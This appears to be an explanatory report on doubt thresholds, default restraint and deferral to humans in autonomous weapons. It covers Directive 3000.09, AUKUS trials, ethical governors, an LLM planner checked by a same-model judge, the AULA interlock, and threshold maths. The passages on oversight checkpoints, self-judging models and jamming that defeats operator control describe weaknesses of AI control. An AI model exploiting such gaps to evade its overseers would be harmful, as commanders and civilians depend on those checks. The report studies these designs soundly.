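# Doubt thresholds and default restraint in autonomous military systems, and the question of a coalition fallback rule

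## What it means for an autonomous system to be in doubt

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have had some in service for years. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives as examples mines, certain loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target), the close-in guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that intercept projectiles fired at vehicles. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and almost all except mines have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

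The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in US weapons since 2012. Whichever definition is used, a weapon that selects its own targets needs a rule for when it cannot identify what it has detected or determine whether its orders cover the case.

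An autonomous system is in doubt when an estimate falls below a required number or when it cannot confirm a condition in its orders, both of which engineers can specify. The required number is the doubt threshold, the level of certainty the system must reach before it may act. Below the threshold, another rule applies, and if that rule tells the system to hold fire or break off, it is a restraint default. A false engagement is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target, and a missed threat is a failure to engage something hostile. With the same sensors and software, a stricter threshold reduces false engagements but increases missed threats.

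### What the law asks of any attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains the law's main rules to weapons designers in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), drawing on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

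The principle of distinction requires forces to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets that test by its nature, while a bridge meets it only through its location, purpose or use.

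Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whoever applies the rule needs some idea of who is near the target and how much military advantage destroying it would bring.

The rule on precautions in attack requires forces to do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

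The United States is not a party to the Protocol, as Trumbull points out, though distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law. Australia and Britain are parties, so even close allies have different treaty obligations. The law requires less than absolute certainty. On Trumbull's reading, it requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment of the information that people have or should have had, and the Protocol's separate provisions on doubtful status add to that standard.

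These duties fall on people, so the ICRC concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must ensure in advance that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. A doubt threshold is therefore a judgement that a person makes before the target appears.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a warship carries an autonomous defensive weapon, and an unknown boat is approaching fast. Doubt can arise at each of the six steps of the engagement: detect, classify, check the rules, decide, act and reassess.

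Detection begins with physical measurements such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed or sound. At this stage the system may be unable to distinguish the boat from waves, or to confirm that the object on its radar is the one it was tracking a minute ago. An opponent can also create doubt or false certainty. The 2012 version of the US directive, quoted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that lead to unintended engagements. Jamming overwhelms a sensor with noise, but the system at least registers the loss of usable data. Spoofing feeds the sensor a plausible false signal, so the system's confidence may remain high.

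To classify the boat, software compares those measurements with a target profile, a general description of a type of target by its shape, its radar or infrared signature, or its speed and direction. The result may be a score such as 0.93. Trumbull shows how a good score can hide a serious error with an invented example of a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. An operator who knew only the first figure would badly misjudge the weapon. Trumbull adds that a system trained on synthetic data may perform differently in the field, a case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use.

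A fast boat is harder to classify than a tank. The same hull can carry fishermen, smugglers or attackers, and whether it is a target depends on its use. The ICRC considers such objects poorly suited to target profiles because their status depends on context that a general description does not capture. A score for "hostile" therefore includes a guess about intention, which no sensor measures directly.

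Next the system checks the engagement against its limits: the permitted area and hours, the permitted types of target, and the rules of engagement, which are a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. It may need to determine whether the boat is inside the zone where the ship may fire, whether the order authorising autonomous fire lapsed at midnight, and whether other vessels are within the weapon's blast radius. A system can assign a very high probability to the boat being hostile and still be unable to settle any of these questions.

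The system decides by comparing its estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and the system estimates a 0.93 probability that a boat is hostile, the estimate passes. The remaining doubt is about how reliable the 0.93 is, which depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If the system is well calibrated, about 93 of every 100 boats with that score are hostile and seven are not.

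The facts can change while a weapon is on its way to a target. Long-range conventional weapons have the same problem, but autonomy lengthens the delay, because a loitering munition may strike hours or days after a human last made a choice. Trumbull gives the example of a munition that spends 24 hours searching 100 square miles for enemy tanks. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank it finds in an open field where fighting is under way. If it finds the same tank driving through a town, the attack may be unlawful even though the classification is still correct.

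After the first shot, the system must reassess whether the boat is still a threat before it fires again. The boat may have stopped, turned away or begun to sink. Smoke and damage also change the signature that the profile describes, and the system often has worse data than it had before the first shot.

Commanders can reduce the harm caused by acting in doubt without improving the classifier. For a drone that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, Trumbull suggests flying at night, staying 500 feet away from schools, and using a smaller munition. Only the distance from schools makes a strike on a bus much less likely. Flying at night mainly means that the bus would be empty, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object.

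### Doubt about facts and doubt about rules

The steps above mix two kinds of doubt that call for different remedies. Doubt about facts concerns what the object is, what it is doing and who is near it. Another sensor, a closer look or thirty more seconds of tracking may settle it. The other kind is doubt about rules, meaning whether this system may act here and now against this kind of target. Only a clearer order, or a person with the authority to give one, can settle that, because more sensor data cannot supply a missing authorisation.

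Doubt about the facts and doubt about the rules can be hard to tell apart. If one navy treats a fast, direct approach as hostile and another waits until it sees a weapon, their systems may report different probabilities that the same boat is hostile, even when they record the same observable details. The disagreement would look factual but come from the difference in rules. Legal questions also vary with the setting. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), introduces a catalogue of 43 land, naval and air scenarios, each with questions for states to work through but no answers.

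A system in doubt has four possible responses:

- It can act anyway, if its designers or commanders have allowed for that.
- It can hold, taking no action on the target while it goes on tracking. Where the system declines to decide at all, engineers speak of abstention.
- It can ask a human. This is deferral: the system passes the decision to a person and waits for an answer.
- It can break off, abandoning an engagement that has already begun.

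The risk of holding or deferring depends on how much time is left. Holding for a minute carries little risk when an approaching boat is ten miles away, but may be fatal when it is 500 metres away. Deferring to a person helps with either kind of doubt, provided that the person can be reached, has the authority to decide, and knows something the machine does not.

### Three ships and one fast boat

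In a hypothetical example of the coalition problem, three allied ships sail together, and the autonomous system on each is tracking the same fast boat. All three systems use the same definition of "hostile" and require a certainty of 0.90 before they may fire.

| System | Estimated chance that the boat is hostile | Meets the 0.90 threshold? | National rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | Yes | May fire without further approval | May fire |
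| B | 0.70 | No | Must hold below the threshold | Holds |
| C | 0.95 | Yes | Needs human approval | Asks and waits |

A and B disagree about how likely the boat is to be hostile, though B's estimate of 0.70 still makes it more likely hostile than not. B may have a worse view, or it may have detected something that A missed, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. A and C agree closely about the boat but operate under different rules. C has the highest certainty of the three, yet it cannot fire on its own because its state has imposed a national caveat, a limit on what its forces may do inside a coalition operation.

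If each system follows only its own orders, A may fire while its partners are holding or waiting. Whether it should depends on the coalition fallback rule, which allies agree on in advance to decide what their systems do when they disagree or cannot confirm agreement. One possible rule would make A hold because B holds. It might also make A wait for C's officer, but that is a different requirement because the officer's approval would add permission and possibly no new fact about the boat. The agreement between A and C may also be weaker evidence than it appears. If both use the same radar feed or software, they can make a shared-cause error, a mistake that several systems make together because they share data, sensors or software, or because the same party deceives them.

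### Why allied navies face the question now

The navies of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are already assembling the kind of fleet in which this case could arise. The three countries belong to the AUKUS security partnership, whose second "pillar" covers advanced technology and includes a series of exercises with uncrewed craft called Maritime Big Play. In October 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence, operators in the United States controlled craft near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled craft off the American coast. The partners also shared and processed maritime data from all three nations. PACOM's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024), a release from the US Indo-Pacific Command, describes the trial as a step towards one control system for all of AUKUS. According to the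 Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026), personnel in Australia operated an extra-large underwater vehicle in Britain in July 2025.

The best-known exercise in the series began in late 2025, though it is often dated to February 2026; the Australian government announced it on 19 February. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes more than 200 military personnel, scientists and industry staff testing about 30 capabilities on Australia's east coast. One of these, a one-way attack munition (a drone that destroys itself on impact), struck a target at range. The Royal Navy listed a shared approach to command-and-control software and a common "autonomous baseline" among the partners' priorities for the rest of 2026.

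Since then the allies have begun to put one country's weapons on another's craft. Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026) reports that a British uncrewed submarine launched an inert American Mk 48 torpedo in Scotland on 13 September 2026. In October a British uncrewed boat launched American underwater vehicles off California in simulated attacks on surface targets, according to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). In such a pairing it is no longer obvious whose rules of engagement the system should check. The issue also extends beyond AUKUS. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) reports that Australian, Japanese and American personnel linked their autonomous vessels at an exercise in Japan that autumn.

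In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, writes that each ally builds its own national rules into its systems on when a machine may engage, must ask or must stop. One formation can therefore contain systems that would fire on a contact and others that would hold. Oktenli argues that shared software and a common baseline are useful but do not give commanders a plain statement of each ally's rules. Oktenli bases the argument on these differences in national rules and cites no actual case of allied machines responding differently to the same target. The official accounts of the trials concentrate on control links, shared data and payloads.

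In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, the US Air Force headquarters invites research on how a coalition that rapidly recombines sensors, deciders and shooters from several nations could account for their differing rules of engagement. It asks for proposals that coordinate those rules "without degrading tactical agility".

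## How rules for holding back and asking a human are written

"Hold fire and ask a human" is an incomplete instruction for a machine. Before engineers can build it, someone has to decide what triggers it, what the system does in the meantime, whom it asks, what that person sees, how long the system waits, what happens if no answer comes, and what restores its authority to act. Commanders leave such details out of orders to human subordinates and rely on their judgement, but software will do whatever its programmers happened to write.

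### The parts of a complete protocol

The trigger has to be something the system can measure, such as a confidence score that stays below 0.90 for two seconds, an expired order, or a link that has had no signal for 30 seconds. Triggers about facts need to be separate from triggers about rules, because an officer who can interpret a blurred image may not have the authority to extend an expired order. Each trigger therefore needs its own contact, with a deputy in case that person can't be reached.

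The safe action varies with the weapon. A ship's gun can hold fire and keep tracking its target. A loitering munition eventually runs out of fuel, so its designers must decide where it comes down and whether it disarms itself first. Breaking off an attack with a missile already in flight means steering it somewhere empty. Holding fire may be the most dangerous option for a weapon that protects a crew from incoming missiles.

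A request that reads "Hostile, 0.93" gives an operator only the machine's conclusion. A more useful request would show the evidence behind the score, the exact action the system proposes, the time left to respond, and what will happen if the operator does nothing.

How long a system can wait for a human's answer depends on the target's distance and speed and the time needed to stop it. Suppose a fast boat is 3,000 metres from a warship and closing at 20 metres per second, about 39 knots, and the captain wants it stopped before it comes within 500 metres. It will reach that line in 125 seconds. If aiming, firing and checking the result take 25 seconds, the officer has 100 seconds to answer. If the system first detects the boat at 1,200 metres, the officer has 10 seconds to answer.

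If the operator doesn't answer in time, the protocol can treat silence as refusal, so that the system acts only if someone approves, or as consent, so that it acts unless someone objects. The difference may be hardly noticeable while the link works and the operator is alert, but if a radio fails, the system holds back under the first rule and acts under the second.

A system needs a separate rule for regaining permission to fire. If the threshold is 0.90 and the score wavers between 0.89 and 0.91, a system that regains permission as soon as the score recovers will keep switching between holding and firing. Engineers can prevent this by making permission harder to regain than to lose, for example by requiring a score of 0.95 for five seconds. Human approval also needs limits. For example, permission to fire on a boat racing towards the ship should lapse if the boat turns away.

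### Finish within the limits, or stop and ask

The current public text of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete each engagement within a time, an area and other operational limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify that the design meets this rule before formal development begins. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the rule itself.

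The trigger for holding back or asking a human is a limit on the engagement, and the directive gives no figure for how sure a system must be about its target. A munition that is still searching when its permitted 24 hours run out triggers the rule. If the same munition finds a possible tank in its third hour and gives it a confidence score of 0.60, the rule does not apply unless a commander has made a minimum score one of the operational limits. The directive does tell the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but these concern the general performance of autonomy in weapons. It leaves the doubt threshold for a particular target to the people who design and command each weapon.

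Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated copy of the newer text published by the think tank CNAS, he points out that the limit on area is new and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the testing requirement has softened. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

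The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a system that could not finish an engagement in time to terminate it or "seek" human input before continuing. The 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the older rule allowed a weapon to send a request and continue without an answer, while the newer rule requires one.

The 2012 version also had a lost-communications rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its link degraded or failed, it was not to select and engage targets that no authorised operator had already chosen. The rule did not cover fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon dropped it in 2023. Dropping it may have made little practical difference. The 2012 text already allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard categories.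 Under the 2023 text, a drone that picks its own targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, and Scharre notes that a weapon with such a mode must go through review. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review.

The 2023 text keeps only a general duty to minimise failures, and lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes. The Department of Defense adds that minimising failure does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". US policy therefore accepts some false engagements so that weapons remain useful, and does not require restraint for every kind of doubt.

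The directive requires interfaces to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not specify how long the system must wait for an answer or who answers if the operator is unavailable.

President Trump's order of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September 2026. It also requires a review every year after that, which according to CSIS is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The new text must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. The order does not mention the directive's rule on stopping or asking a human.

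The same order requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action earlier in the year against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

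A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent such incidents and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable for a new command due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, and mentions no revision. That is weak evidence, since the article is not about the directive and the Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it.

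### Software that forbids force until conditions are met

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed putting restraint into a robot's control software, whereas a policy directive governs what people build. He described an "ethical governor" in his 2007 technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior* and later developed a prototype in simulation. The name comes from the mechanical governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can block lethal actions.

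The governor applies prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the mission's orders and rules of engagement. Before it checks these constraints, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the attack must be militarily necessary, and the system must have identified the target with sufficient certainty. The governor then checks that the attack would violate no prohibition and that at least one obligation calls for it. If either check fails, the weapon does not fire. If both succeed, the governor looks for a choice of weapon and aim that keeps expected harm to civilians proportionate.

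The governor forbids force by default and permits it only when every condition holds. A missing fact therefore has the same effect as an unfavourable one. If the system cannot establish that the approaching boat is hostile, the condition for firing is not met, so it needs no separate instruction about doubt.

A governor can check whether a classifier's score exceeds a threshold, but not whether the score is justified. In Trumbull's school-bus example, a misidentified bus could pass the identification test with a high score. The governor also cannot enforce a prohibition that its programmers left out.

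*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser version of the idea. It describes software that uses a language model to turn plain-language commands into instructions for drones and ground robots at a simulated military checkpoint. One of the software's 30 written rules covers doubt: "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." Others forbid violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and limit the robots to observing and reporting where noncombatants may be nearby. For an unknown vehicle, the rules require reconnaissance, identification and warning, in that order, and allow escalation only if the system confirms a threat.

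When a command arrives, the software searches the rule base for the three rules with the most similar wording. It puts these into a prompt with the position and status of each robot, and the language model returns a list of devices and actions. A second check, called JudgeLLM, then compares this plan with the rules before anything moves. JudgeLLM uses the same underlying model with different instructions.

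Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to each of four small open models running on a workstation without a graphics processor. The commands ranged from "Hold all positions" to reports of unknown vehicles at two gates at once. One deliberately broke a rule by ordering everything to the east gate, which would leave the other gates uncovered. The researchers scored each run for "hybrid" success, which was the judge's overall verdict, and for "strict" success, which required every action and rule to be exactly right.

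Gemma-2B, the smallest model, passed all ten commands on both measures and was the fastest, averaging 4.17 seconds from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B passed 80 percent on the hybrid measure and 70 percent on the strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B was the slowest, averaging 6.79 seconds, and did worst, failing every scenario in the unknown-vehicle, multiple-event and rule-breaking categories.

| Scenario (hybrid success, %) | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
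|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Recovery of coverage | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking command | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

These results show that different models can behave very differently under the same written rules. They give little information about the ambiguous-intent rule, because Solanki and colleagues did not run the system with and without it. The rule may also have been missing from the prompt in cases where it applied. In their worked example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the search retrieves the rules on the inspection sequence, verifying identity and protecting restricted zones, but not the one on ambiguous intent. The inspection sequence calls for similar behaviour, so the omission may have done no harm in that case. Still, a default meant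 to apply whenever the system is unsure should not depend on whether a search for similar wording retrieves it.

Using one model as both planner and judge adds a further weakness. Suppose each misses one violation in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one violation in a hundred gets past both, but if the judge always misses what the planner misses, one in ten still gets through and the second check adds nothing. This would be a shared-cause error inside a single system. It also affects the hybrid scores, since each model judged its own plans.

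Another checkpoint rule forbids operators to override the safety rules or the rules of engagement. Under the American directive, a human can allow an engagement to continue when asked, but under this rule an operator's order is not enough if the conditions for force are unmet.

### Orders written before the doubt arises

Armed forces already use "mission command" to prepare subordinates for losing contact with headquarters. A commander explains the purpose, method and desired end state of an operation, and subordinates use that intent to make their own decisions when no further orders come. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this model suits increasingly autonomous machines better than constant human control, but find that several of its principles only partly apply to machines. A machine that has only a list of permitted targets cannot safely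 work out, as a junior officer can, what a commander would have wanted in a situation that nobody foresaw.

One response is to do more of the thinking beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would consult experts and, without the pressure of an approaching threat, authorise an autonomous system to take particular actions in particular future circumstances.

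Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, considers three kinds of operation. Some systems act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as underwater vehicles on long surveillance missions, act so slowly that a person's attention drifts. In swarms, many systems act at once. Simulation can bring the first two to a human pace. Planners could slow down an engagement that would last seconds and work through each decision, or compress a voyage of weeks into the moments that call for judgement. For a swarm, they could break down its collective decisions and study the results of many simulated runs.

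The commander would have to go through this "advance control planning", along with exercises and trials, before signing. The aim is for the person accepting responsibility to know how the system behaves and be confident that it can identify legitimate targets. Investigators could later compare what the system did with what the commander had authorised.

For the fast boat, such a directive might tell the system to keep tracking at any score below 0.90, warn the boat by loudspeaker at 2,000 metres, and fire only if it sees a weapon and the officer has given permission. If the link fails, the directive might forbid firing altogether or allow the ship's close-in gun to engage only incoming missiles. Devitt proposes a method for writing these directives but leaves their legal and operational content to the drafters, so a directive could be restrictive or permissive.

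The medical comparison is limited because a patient who signs a care directive accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of other people, including civilians who have not agreed to them. Writing an order carefully in advance makes responsibility clearer, but it does not make the order lawful in circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

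*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such orders while a system is running. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) places a checkpoint, the "legal interlock", between an AI agent and its actions. For a military system, the checkpoint would apply machine-readable versions of the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. It can allow an act, deny it or escalate it to the responsible person. A fourth verdict, "forward", takes none of that person's time.

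When the agent escalates, the human reviewer receives an exact description of the proposed act and the chain of authority behind it. If the reviewer approves, the checkpoint executes only that act. For the most serious classes of engagement, the orders can require approval from both a commander and a legal officer, and the same mechanism could in principle combine approvals from several allies. The agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation. Too many requests could still overwhelm the reviewer, so the orders set a maximum rate. If the agent exceeds it, the checkpoint narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Blycha and colleagues accept that the quality of the human's judgement lies outside the architecture.

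Blycha and colleagues also suggest a component that learns from past human decisions. It could deny an act or ask for more approval, but never widen the agent's authority. The orders can require this component to run on a different model from the agent, a precaution that the checkpoint experiment lacked. They cite research by Panickssery and others, who found that language models recognise their own outputs and score them more favourably than those of other models.

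AULA deals explicitly with lost communications. Hardware inside the weapon would enforce part of its orders, so a denial would still take effect without a link. A device out of contact loses its authority when it reaches limits that the orders set beforehand. A recall, however, only works once the device receives it. If authority lapses after six hours without contact and the commander revokes it one hour into the silence, the weapon could keep acting on it for another five hours. A shorter limit reduces that period but also cuts short valid missions.

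The architecture is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. They also acknowledge that orders written in advance can omit something important, and that the clauses do not constrain anything they omit.

### When nobody answers

The designs differ most clearly when the system sends a request, or meets a situation that would call for one, and hears nothing.

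| Design | What happens without an answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An engagement that cannot finish within its limits must end | How long to wait, and what to do about a lost link in general |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012), for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | The weapon may engage only targets that an operator had already selected | What to do if the situation around those targets changes |
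| Arkin's ethical governor | Force stays forbidden unless every condition holds | Whether the inputs are correct |
| Checkpoint rules of Solanki and colleagues | The robots keep monitoring while intent is ambiguous | Whom to ask, and how long to monitor |
| Devitt's advance control directive | The system follows the commander's earlier instructions | What those instructions should be, and what to do in cases they do not cover |
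| AULA | An escalated act does not proceed, and authority lapses at preset limits | How long the limits should be |

Suppose the warship's system loses its link to the officer while the boat is approaching with a score of 0.70. Under the checkpoint rules, the system keeps watching. The ethical governor also withholds force if 0.70 is below the certainty it requires. Under an advance control directive, the outcome depends on what the commander wrote. AULA blocks the shot if the orders reserve it for human approval. The American rule may not apply, because the boat is still inside the permitted area and the permitted time has not expired.

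If the score is 0.93, the governor can allow the shot without contacting anyone, provided its other conditions hold. AULA can do the same if the orders authorise the system to fire at that score and its authority has not lapsed. The lack of a human reply therefore prevents firing only when the rules require a reply.

With some defensive weapons, an operator's silence counts as consent rather than refusal. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate an engagement. Within its limits, such a weapon can fire at an incoming missile while its operator stays silent. Once it can no longer finish an engagement within those limits, the rule on obtaining input applies and silence counts as refusal.

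An opponent who can jam the link can exploit either convention. Jamming can keep a weapon from firing at a real attacker if silence means refusal, and it removes the operator's chance to stop a mistake if silence means consent.

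## How a threshold is calculated and calibrated

Every protocol of this kind needs a number for how sure the system must be. The 0.90 used so far in the fast boat example has not been justified. The number can be derived with decision theory from the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### From losses to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the boat is hostile. Let F be the loss if the system fires on a boat that is not hostile (a false engagement), and M the loss if it holds fire on one that is (a missed threat). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Holding is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pM. Firing has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

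p > F/(F + M)

If F is 90 and M is 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. System A, which estimated the probability at 0.93, faces an expected loss of 6.3 from firing and 9.3 from holding, so it fires. System B, which estimated it at 0.70, faces an expected loss of 27 from firing and 7 from holding, so it holds.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the same reasoning to classifiers in general. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it the whole sum. The losses need not be financial. Multiplying them all by the same factor changes no decision, so only the ratio of F to M matters.

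The same calculation also shows the relative harms that a given threshold assumes. A threshold of 0.99 implies that a false engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed threat, and 0.50 implies that the two are equally bad. For a gun that is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, a missed threat might be nine times as bad as a false engagement. The threshold would then be 0.10, and the gun would fire at many objects that were probably not missiles.

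Even a correct decision to fire usually causes some loss. In Elkan's general version, F is the extra loss from firing rather than holding when the boat is harmless, and M is the extra loss from holding rather than firing when it is hostile. Suppose that holding fire on a hostile boat causes a loss of 10, while firing on it causes a loss of 4 because the shot may miss or debris may hit another vessel. M is then 6 and the threshold is 90/96, or about 0.94, so System A would now hold fire.

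M also depends on what the ship can still do later. While a hostile boat is far away, M is small and the threshold is close to 1. As the boat approaches and the ship has fewer chances left to stop it, M rises and the threshold falls, so a fixed threshold is correct for only one stage of an engagement.

### Adding the option to ask

Now suppose the system can also defer to a human who is always right. Asking then carries a fixed penalty d, for the time lost and the attention taken from other work, whatever the boat turns out to be. Firing is better than asking when (1 − p)F is less than d, which means p is above 1 − d/F. Holding is better than asking when pM is less than d, which means p is below d/M. The system should ask when p is between those two values.

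With F at 90, M at 10 and d at 1, the system fires on its own only above 0.989, holds below 0.10, and otherwise asks. The table shows how the range in which it asks narrows as the penalty for asking increases. The table does not account for the national rule that makes system C ask every time.

| Cost of asking (d) | Holds below | Fires above | A (0.93) | B (0.70) | C (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
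| 1 | 0.10 | 0.989 | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.944 | Asks | Asks | Fires |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.911 | Fires | Holds | Fires |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.900 | Fires | Holds | Fires |

The range of probabilities in which asking is worthwhile disappears when d reaches FM/(F + M), which is 9 here. At a probability of 0.90, firing and holding each have an expected loss of 9. At any other probability, the better option has a smaller expected loss, so even a perfect answer can't reduce the expected loss by more than 9.

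Engineers call this a reject option. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems in 1970, treating all errors as equally serious. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c, the system answers "yes" when the probability is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each cutoff the probability falls on. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a "yes". In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), Hu gives the version for unequal errors used here and credits the limit on d to Pietraszek. Hu adds that the penalty for an error may be clear from the application, but the penalty for a rejection is generally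 unknown.

For a weapon, d also changes from minute to minute. If late detection leaves the officer 10 seconds to answer instead of 100, and pushes d above 9, then by this calculation the system should stop asking and apply its own threshold of 0.90. Commanders who want a human decision at close range therefore have to require one with a separate rule.

The assumption that the human is always right widens the range of probabilities in which the machine should ask. If the officer instead wrongly approves fire on 5 percent of harmless boats and wrongly refuses it on 5 percent of hostile ones, with d still at 1, the range shrinks from 0.10–0.989 to about 0.39–0.983. Almost all of the change is at the lower limit. At a probability of 0.20, asking has a higher expected loss than holding (4.7 compared with 2), because the officer might wrongly approve fire on a boat that the machine would have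 left alone.

### Systems that learn when to decline

Selective prediction applies Chow's idea to modern classifiers by having the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the method from Chow through El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who in 2017 formalised "risk-coverage curves" for deep neural networks. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers, and risk is its error rate in those cases. Suppose a classifier judges 100 boats and gets ten wrong. If withholding its 30 least confident answers removes eight of the mistakes, coverage falls to 70 percent and risk falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, or two errors in 70. The other 30 boats still need a decision, so the navy must either hold fire on them or find people to judge them.

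A low score can reveal only some kinds of doubt. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. An ambiguous boat looks like both the fishing boats and the attackers in the training data, while a novel one looks like nothing in it. Most of the common classifiers learn only the boundary between classes, so they can give a novel object a high score if it falls far from that boundary. Detecting novelty requires a separate check of how closely the input resembles the training data. The causes of novelty that Hendrickx and colleagues list include broken sensors, gradual changes in the data, and examples built to mislead the classifier.

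In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", which also takes account of how good the human is. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the method includes the expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. The system then hands over the cases in which the person is likely to do better, which may not be the ones in which its confidence is lowest. In fog, an officer may see less than the radar detects, so asking the officer about a boat scored at 0.70 may achieve little. But the same officer may know the local fishing fleet and be able to correct a mistake the system made with high confidence.

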